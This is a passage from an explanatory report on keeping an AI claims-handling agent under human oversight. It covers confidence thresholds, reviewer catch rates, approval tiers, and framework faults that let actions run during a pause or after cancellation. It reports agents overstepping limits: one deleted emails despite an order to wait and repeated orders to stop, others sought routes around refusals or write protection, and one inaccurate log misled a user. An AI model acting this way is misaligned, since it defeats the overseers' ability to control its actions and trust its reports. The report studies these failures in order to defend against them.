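*Selective prediction* means answering only when a score, such as the estimated probability that the answer is right, reaches a set threshold. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

Suppose the agent drafts recommendations for 1,000 claims, some with incomplete files, and 80 of the drafts are wrong. Each draft has a score between 0 and 1.

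| Threshold | Recommendations given | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8.0% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 26 | 85% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 stops another 250 drafts, of which 20 are wrong and 230 are right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. With the earlier figures of €20 for a review, an 80% catch rate and a €10,000 loss, reviewing one of these drafts costs €180 on average, including losses from missed errors, and stopping it costs €150, so the higher threshold is slightly cheaper. If the loss is only €2,000, review costs €52 and the lower threshold is better.

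All of this requires a score that separates right drafts from wrong ones. The easiest score to get is the confidence the model states when asked. This confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, for example if the model is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence. If a model gives every draft a confidence of 0.95, both thresholds let all 80 errors through. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence was a poor measure of uncertainty and transferred badly to new tasks, although further training can improve it.

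A confidence score calibrated in normal conditions can also fail when conditions change, as in the database outage. An agent can apply a confidence threshold in addition to checking claims against sources, but a high score should never replace a missing document.

### What conformal methods promise

A *conformal method* sets the threshold using examples that people have labelled and guarantees how often it will catch a certain kind of error. Goo and colleagues used one to catch unsupported citations. People first identified a set of unsupported citations, and a checking model scored how well each source seemed to support its claim.

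With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as its threshold. It then flags every new citation that scores at or below that level. The score of a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 possible places in the order, so the system has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. In general, for n examples and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

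(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A 99% target therefore needs at least 99 labelled errors. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list, so the system would have to flag everything.

The guarantee holds even if the checking model is poor, but a poor model will flag many sound citations, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many sound drafts the system holds back. It covers the share of errors caught, not the risk that remains. If 80 of 1,000 drafts are unsupported, a 90% catch rate still lets about 8 through. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a supported recommendation is the right one.

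The method assumes *exchangeability*, which here means that new unsupported citations come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues showed that it can miss most errors when this assumption fails. They set a threshold using easily recognised errors, in which claims were paired with the wrong passages from the same paper. The threshold caught 90% of such errors, but only 37% in a harder set in which the source was on topic but didn't support the claim. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee but requires more reviews.

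The insurer should therefore use real errors from its own agent, such as citing the plumber's report as evidence of a sudden burst. Randomly mismatched documents would make the threshold look far safer than it is.

### What to deliver without a recommendation

When a draft fails the check, the agent should first try to fill the gap within its scope, for example by asking the plumber about the cause. If it gets no answer, it should hand over its findings without a recommendation and state what is missing and what would fill the gap. For the ceiling claim, its note could read: "The policy was in force on 3 May and covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. The ceiling repairs cost €2,300. The plumber's report does not state how long the joint had leaked, and only the customer describes a sudden burst. A written statement from the plumber about the cause would fill this gap. I have not recommended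 paying or rejecting the claim."

Each finding should link to its source. The note leaves out the proposed payment of €2,100 because a handler could approve that figure without settling the cause. If sources conflict, the note should report what each one says. In a test by Liu and colleagues, for example, a file's own data give its version as 2024, but the official register lists 2025.

### Would a hedged recommendation do as well?

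The agent could instead send the handler its draft with a warning: "Pay €2,100, but the cause of the leak is uncertain." This lets the work continue, and an experienced handler may know how to resolve the doubt. Human review can also repair weak drafts. In *DealsFlow*, reviewers reduced unsupported claims from ten to two.

A hedged recommendation is suitable if only a question of judgement remains, as in the first burst-pipe claim. If a fact is missing, the hedge doesn't supply it, and the handler can still approve the recommendation. Because people tend to accept fluent output, the handler may approve it without looking for the missing fact.

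*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) shows how a wrong suggestion can affect medical experts, and what happens when the system withholds it. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, each with its own treatment. The researchers published their study plan before collecting the data.

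The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six patients, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of an AI model's predictions or only those likely to help. When a prediction was withheld, the second group saw a message that the model deferred to them.

For the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed needed treatments more often than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. The researchers warn that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

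The study tests the objection only indirectly, because no group saw a prediction with a written warning. But the AI showed each prediction as a score from 0 to 100, so clinicians were misled even by output that expressed likelihood. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones, so it would probably help less.

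For the insurer, the equivalent of undertreatment is leaving a valid claim unpaid. A handler might take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that something is wrong with the claim. The clinicians were given no reason for the AI's silence, whereas the agent names the missing fact in its note and says it isn't recommending rejection. Whether this prevents the bias is untested, so the insurer should compare how often handlers reject valid claims with and without such a note.

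## Placing review points where a person can judge

When the agent has the policy record, a supported recommendation and an amount within its scope, the handler's review is the last safeguard. The earlier cost comparison assumed that a handler catches 80% of wrong drafts. With the other figures unchanged, review costs less than having a handler work through the claim from scratch only if the handler catches more than 35% of them. Recent studies of people checking agents' work have found catch rates from 14% to 76%, depending on the task and what the reviewers could see.

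### How many errors reviewers catch

The lowest rate comes from the largest study. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer.

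People did better in a study of everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They may have approved some of the others because they wanted them, not because they missed the problem. For example, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

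Errors in finished work can be harder to spot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code contained silent defects, which passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a handler's confidence is weak evidence that a draft is right.

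Experts reviewing written arguments also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Those unsupported conclusions are the same kind of fault as the "sudden burst" in the ceiling claim.

None of these studies tested claims handlers. An insurer can measure its own catch rate by adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue, disabling payment for them, and counting how many the handlers send back.

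### Why reviewers miss errors

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes part of the problem. The more a system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it. A handler who only approves drafts gets little practice at assessing water damage.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe two biases that affect review. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. The insurer could hide the agent's figure on a sample of claims until the handler has entered their own. This would reduce anchoring and keep handlers practised at assessing claims themselves.

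Many reviewers check the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants went beyond the automatic checks, but in 23 of those they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but overlooked its meaning in five of these. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should have been zero, but rerunning the example might not have. A box marked "I have checked this claim" does little to prevent generic checks, so the review screen should include a specific question, such as "Which document shows when the leak began?"

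People review less carefully when prompts are repetitive. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the experiment with the dangerous commands suggests that many people click without reading. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A harness therefore shouldn't treat a run of approvals as a sign of growing trust and stop prompting.

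Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompting, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

A visible failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs a larger test.

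### What a useful review requires

A person has to review the agent's action before it becomes hard to undo, whether the agent is about to make a payment or email a customer that their policy covers the damage.

The handler must also see the exact action. The harness should take the amount, the bank account and the claim number from the tool call, because an agent's summary can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a browser agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. If any detail of a payment changes after the handler approves it, the approval should lapse.

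Even the exact action can mislead a reviewer if the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look fine. The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests, half of them forbidden.

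| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

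Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The gain from organising it better could be due to chance, since the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points included zero. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory. Still, a statement of the combined effect is easy to add and takes the reviewer no extra time.

For the first burst-pipe claim, the screen could read, "This pays €1,640 for the whole floor. The photographs show damage to part of it." Below that, it should link to the photographs, the invoice and the policy record, and let the handler pay for the whole floor, pay only for the damaged boards, or send the draft back. A handler who sees only an approve button has to work out the other options alone.

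A clearer screen can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a screen that listed each requirement of a task, marked it as met, unknown or contradicted, and showed the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed (77%, compared with 73% on the ordinary screen). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6. The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so when that reasoning was wrong, an unmet requirement could get a green tick. The insurer's screen should give a green tick only to facts that the harness has verified.

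The reviewer has to know the subject. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The insurer should choose reviewers who understand water damage, even if they have rarely used an agent. Reviewers also need the authority to return a draft without a manager penalising them for the delay.

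Finally, the reviewer needs time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference is probably the time it took to fix the defect. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a handler who reviews for six hours a day can check 36 claims. If the agent drafts 100 a day, one handler would have less than four minutes for each, so the insurer would have to add handlers or slow the agent down.

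### Actions, plans, drafts and monitoring

A designer can involve a person at several stages, and each has its own weakness.

| Form of review | What the person judges | Main weakness | Use for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One tool call | Attention falls as prompts accumulate | Payments and other costly steps |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The agent may learn something that makes the plan wrong | Unusual claims with several contractors |
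| Reviewing a draft | A finished recommendation and its evidence | A fluent draft can hide a gap | Every recommendation |
| Monitoring with a right to interrupt | Work in progress | The effect may come before the person reacts | Assessing photographs and invoices |

People seem to give plans more attention than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. People also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more errors when reviewing plans.

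A plan can't settle choices that come up later. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' browser agent compared museum prices, it assumed that the user lived in Washington State when one museum showed all its prices together. It assumed that the user lived elsewhere when an aquarium's website required users to tick a box to claim residency. Nobody would have found either assumption in the plan. The claims agent's plan may likewise include "deduct the excess" without showing which excess the agent will use.

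Monitoring works only if the person can react in time. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Monitoring therefore suits work that someone can undo, but a payment needs an approval gate.

### What Claude Code users do in practice

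Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people move from approving an agent's steps to monitoring its work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9% of turns, which fits this change because someone who approves each step in advance has less need to interrupt. Anthropic notes that part of the shift may come from users changing a setting, since the product asked for manual approval by default at the time.

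When people interrupted Claude, 32% did so to supply technical context or a correction, and 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% had already received enough help, 7% wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% changed their request. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask at the wrong moments.

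On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and the drop may also reflect experienced users taking on more of the complex work.

These figures don't measure how many errors people missed. When a user doesn't interrupt, the usage data look the same whether the agent did everything right or the user overlooked a mistake. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is encouraging, but Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

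The pattern may also not carry over to insurance, because a handler can't test a claim the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic says the shift to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Sorting actions into tiers

To keep the number of reviews manageable, the insurer can adapt AWS's three tiers to the claims agent and add a fourth for especially costly payments.

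| Tier | Actions of the claims agent | Review |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | Reading the file, saving a draft assessment | None, apart from spot checks |
| Minor and easy to correct | Asking the customer for another photograph | The agent acts and notifies the handler |
| Costly or hard to reverse | Paying or rejecting a claim, telling the customer what the policy covers | A handler approves first |
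| Especially costly, but within scope | Paying more than €3,000 | Two handlers assess the claim separately |

In the top tier, the second handler should work from the file before seeing the first handler's decision. Otherwise, both may accept the same mistake in the draft. Automated reviewers have a similar problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made them worth only about two independent votes.

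The harness should assign the tiers using fixed rules. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against leaving the classification to a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent. A letter in the claim file could cause such a model to classify a payment as low-risk. AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations if each covers a specific operation and somebody can revoke it. For example, the insurer could give the agent standing approval to send photograph requests to the customer named on the policy, but shouldn't extend that approval to all emails.

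Letting users set their own rules may not help. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but "ask" clearly gives little protection by itself, because they then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. People who had to approve every action approved 40% of the same seven actions. Overall, the group with its own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. The rules may not explain the whole gap, because the study didn't assign all participants at random and this group saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask".

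Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer choosing between two agents should therefore compare the review time each requires.

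### When nobody answers

If nobody answers an approval request by its deadline, the request should expire and count as refused. AWS also recommends a safe default, which in most cases means blocking the operation. For the claims agent, the request could go to a second handler after four working hours and expire after two working days.

An expired request blocks the payment, but the claim stays open and the harness adds it to the manager's list of overdue claims. To ask again, the agent has to submit a new request with a fresh policy lookup, because the facts may have changed.

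The agent also mustn't look for a way around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents try to find another way after a user denies a request. This may be useful when a programmer rejects one command and another would do the job safely, but a claims agent that splits a refused payment into two smaller ones has ignored the decision. The harness should block every payment on the claim until a handler responds.

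Waiting for review can cost more than paying without it. If a family is staying in a hotel at €250 a night, as in the earlier example, delaying a payment from Friday to Monday costs an extra €750, while the expected loss from paying without review is €200. The insurer should have a handler on call at weekends for such claims. It shouldn't treat a lack of response as approval, because the agent would then also pay without review whenever the approval system broke down or the queue grew too long.

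For most claims, the agent can work on something else while it waits, so the main drawback is the delay for the customer. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automated reviewer completed about 25% more code changes. These users chose to adopt it, so they may already have differed from the others, but frequent prompts clearly slow work down.

### Should rules require approval of every action?

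Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. In its February study, it wrote that such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its later experiment supports the claim about safety benefits. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers caught 13.6%.

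Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that are more useful when they run for longer. The experiment also compares the automated reviewer with people who had little reason to be careful. Simon Willison, who writes about AI software, points out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test in which an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent had gone too far. In those cases, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

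Reducing the number of prompts may not make people more careful. For a third group in Yan's study, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left participants to review the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who had to review all 18 actions. But the sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

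Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approval prompts work badly, but argue that people still need to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because reviewing only its output misses errors. They recommend that developers add deliberate pauses and help users keep track of what the agent is doing, and that employers rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that commercial agents often offer an automated reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over this reviewer. Users who give up the prompts can therefore lose their say in what the agent is allowed to do.

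A rule that requires approval of every action is easy to audit, but a company could comply with it even if its reviewers missed 86% of dangerous actions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead lists what overseers must be able to do, including staying aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet those demands.

The evidence favours requiring approval for the few actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and proof that the reviews work. For the claims agent, a handler would approve every payment and rejection, and the insurer would have to report what share of planted errors its handlers catch. If that share fell below 35%, the insurer would do better to have handlers assess the claims themselves.

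## Making a stop hold in software

Summer Yue, the safety researcher mentioned earlier, directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she asked an agent running on the software OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

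Yue thinks the size of the inbox was to blame. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. When a long run fills the window, the harness replaces older text with a shorter summary (*compaction*), and Yue thinks her instruction was lost at that point. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Beforehand, Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and she said she might have missed something.

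Whatever the cause, the order to wait existed only as text for the model to read. The agent still had permission to delete emails, and no other software checked whether Yue had approved. Her attempts to stop it also depended on the model. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent continued despite repeated commands to stop. It later saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval first, but that rule is also only text for the model to read. If the agent had been allowed to read the mailbox but not delete from it, her emails would have been protected even if the model had lost every instruction.

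### Three places for a stop condition

A designer can put a stop condition in the model's instructions, in the harness, or in the environment (the access rights, passwords, network rules and outside systems the agent depends on).

| Place | What it can detect | How it fails | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Anything that takes reading and judgement | The model loses the rule, misjudges the case or stops too often | Stop if the letters in the file contradict each other |
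| Harness | Anything visible in a tool call, the log or a counter | An action bypasses the check, or the check has a bug | No payment without a logged policy lookup |
| Environment | Who is acting, on what, and within which fixed limit | The access rights are broader than the task requires | The payment system rejects transfers above €5,000 |

Some stop conditions can only go in the agent's instructions, because a simple check can't tell whether a plumber's report supports a sudden burst. The harness can still require the agent to attach a passage about the cause, which at least makes missing evidence visible. The payment system has even less information about the claim, but its limit holds if both the model and the harness fail. It would allow two €4,000 payments for one burst pipe, so the harness has to add them up. Tallam recommends that an action go ahead only if every layer that applies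 to it approves.

A check in the harness can also use a second model to judge the agent's actions, as the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. Such a reviewer can misjudge an action, but it doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own mistake.

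If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the reviewer blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the reason for it has passed. A stop condition should work this way. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that the reviewer rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove it, which is apparently how Yue's agent lost its rule. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code keeps in its settings and applies in every mode. The claims agent's limits likewise belong in a settings file that neither the agent nor a summary of its conversation can change.

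Restrictions in the environment fail when they are too loose. The PocketOS token, for example, was meant for web domains but could delete a live database. Restrictions also don't end the run when they block an action. The coding agents that Lim and Neo tested usually tried to override a file's write protection. So when the payment system rejects a transfer, the harness should stop the claim before the model looks for another way to pay.

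### Instructions compared with a check before each tool call

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested how much a harness adds to instructions. They ran seven models on 144 simulated tasks in staff administration and software operations. In 120 of the tasks, the agent lacked something it needed or the action was otherwise unsafe, while in the other 24 the user had explicitly authorised the action.

The first version of each agent had instructions to work efficiently and not delay. The second had instructions to avoid guessing and to make sure that the user wanted any sensitive operation. The third added three checks that the harness ran before a tool call:

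1. Are all the required inputs present?
2. Can the harness confirm the state that the action depends on? It tries up to five times, half a second apart.
3. Has the user authorised this action? A separate model decides this from the conversation, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

Each check covers one of the three kinds of gap in their scheme. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Instructions: unsafe tasks blocked | Instructions: safe tasks completed | With checks: unsafe tasks blocked | With checks: safe tasks completed |
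|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 4.2% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.5% | 79.2% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

Across all seven models, the agents with checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of the unsafe tasks and completed 75% to 92% of the safe ones. Instructions alone had unpredictable effects. They made GPT-4o safer but almost useless, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given, but they improved GPT-5.4-mini on both measures.

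The checks probably don't account for all of the recovery on safe tasks. The agents with checks were also told not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That instruction addresses exactly the fault that made GPT-4o useless, and the researchers didn't test it without the checks.

The checks didn't block 9% to 12.5% of unsafe tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to the model declining before it called a tool, which left no call to block. These refusals left no structured record of what was missing, whereas the checks recorded the unmet condition for every call they blocked.

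The tasks were also much tidier than real work. The researchers wrote 24 of them and had a model paraphrase those to produce the rest. All of the tasks used simulated tools. With only 24 safe tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. The results support putting checks in the harness, but they can't be used to predict how often a claims agent would stop wrongly.

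Somebody also has to write down what each tool requires. This is manageable for a claims agent with a dozen tools. The researchers expect it to become a governance problem for a general assistant with hundreds, because engineers can't decide alone which actions need approval and from whom.

### When the harness should end a run

A check before a tool call covers only that action. Limits on steps, time, cost, errors and refusals catch problems that only show up over a whole run. The limits below are examples.

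| Trigger | Limit for one claim | Problem it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 40 tool calls | The agent goes round in circles |
| Time | 30 minutes, not counting waits for people | A tool hangs or responds very slowly |
| Cost | €3 of model use | The agent starts too many sub-agents |
| Repeated errors | Four failed policy lookups | A tool has broken down |
| Repeated refusals | Three refused calls | The agent is looking for a way round a restriction |
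| Failed check | One missing policy record | A payment would lack support |

The step, time and cost limits should cover everything the agent starts. If each sub-agent gets its own 40 calls, an agent can exceed the limit by delegating. The harness should also check these limits between actions, because ending a run halfway through a payment would leave the claim in an unsafe state.

An agent can stay within all of these limits and still get the work wrong. Goldman quotes a former OpenAI engineer's warning that an agent with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, 64% of such runs contain at least one error, and a 40-step limit would not stop any of them.

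Repeated refusals are a useful signal because each one means the agent has proposed something it isn't allowed to do. Claude Code's auto mode falls back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the total. Users can't change either limit. The claims agent has far fewer legitimate reasons to run into a restriction than a programming agent does, so the insurer can choose a lower limit for the total.

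When Claude Code has no way to ask anyone, it keeps working after it reaches the limit, although the blocked action doesn't run, according to Anthropic's documentation. An agent left running overnight can therefore keep proposing alternatives, and under Bouke's model each further attempt adds to the risk of an escape. An insurer that uses an agent to process claims overnight would have to end the run itself.

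The agent also learns little from these refusals, because in most sessions it receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". A specific message, like the "outside scope" one suggested earlier, lets the claims agent tell a person what stopped it.

Automatic checks, which developers often call *guardrails*, can also end a run. OpenAI lets developers check the user's request either before the agent starts or while it runs. Checking while it runs saves time, but the agent may already have done some work by the time the request fails the check. When several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that writes the final answer. Neither would examine a payment made by an agent in the middle of the chain. OpenAI therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that carries out the action.

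### Actions that run while the agent is paused

Most developers don't write a harness from nothing. They use a *framework*, a ready-made set of components that includes buttons or commands for approving, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined whether these controls actually prevent effects, and tested them against four requirements:

1. While the run waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
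2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
4. Once the user has learned that a run was cancelled or timed out, none of its actions takes effect any more.

Khan derived this contract from the names of the controls, their documentation and advice to developers. No framework formally promises all of it, so some of the failures may be deliberate design choices, but a person who clicks "reject" will still expect the action not to happen.

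The tests were small programs that used no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. CrewAI, one of the six frameworks, collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so the approval test covers the other five.

| Failure | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| An action runs while a parallel branch awaits approval | All five frameworks with approval gates: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK |
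| An action from before the pause runs again on resuming | Both versions of LangGraph |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | All six frameworks, in some cases only for certain kinds of tool |
| An action takes effect after the framework has reported a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework |

The first failure is the most serious for a review point. Suppose the claims agent asks for approval to pay €1,640 and, in the same step, sends the customer an email announcing the payment. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email. If the handler then rejects the payment, the customer has already been told to expect it. A faster handler couldn't prevent this, because the framework sends the email before returning control to any software that could deliver a decision.

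Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. An approval gate thus holds back later actions, but not those in the same step as the request.

Khan tested whether real models trigger the fault by running four of them on three tasks prone to it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. This happened whenever a model requested the consequential action and a harmless lookup together.

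Khan chose the tasks and placed the consequential action beside the approval request in the test workflow, so the 18% does not estimate how often deployed agents fail. An approval step directly before the action would have held it. In 71 relevant turns on customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, two models never combined a consequential action with a lookup.

But models sometimes request two changes at once. GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 relevant turns on that benchmark. On tasks that clearly called for two changes, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. A newer model may behave differently, but if it did request two changes together, the framework would still run the second. Unless the harness can hold every effect that depends on a pending decision, it should carry out changes one at a time.

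Effects repeat in LangGraph because it resumes by running the interrupted step again from the beginning, so a payment made earlier in that step goes out twice. The three other frameworks that Khan tested for this keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it. Late effects occur because cancelling a run doesn't necessarily interrupt a tool that is already working, so a transfer can still go through after the user sees "cancelled". OpenAI's software avoids one version of this problem because it doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt.

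Users have reported some of these faults too. Khan found 13 public reports of repeated actions, failed cancellations or approval requests that interfered with each other. None described an action that ran while the user was deciding, though a user might never discover that this had happened.

### A gate that every effect must pass

Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. A tool must get a release from the gate just before it changes anything. The gate blocks the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the action has already gone ahead. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise, the gate releases it. The framework can still start actions at the wrong moment, but they have no effect without a release.

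With the gate in place, no action got through in the same 1,200 runs. The gate added about a millisecond to each change and refused no legitimate change in the benchmark tasks that Khan used. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so an independent trial would be useful. The results also depend on several conditions.

Above all, every effect has to pass through the gate. If developers route each tool through it by hand and forget one, that tool acts without any check. Khan also tested network rules that let tools reach only the gate, so that a forgotten tool produces an error, which someone will notice. Tools that write to shared files or pass data to other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

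The developer also has to mark the right actions as needing approval. SoundGate holds only marked actions, so in the earlier example it would still send the customer's email unless the insurer had marked such emails too.

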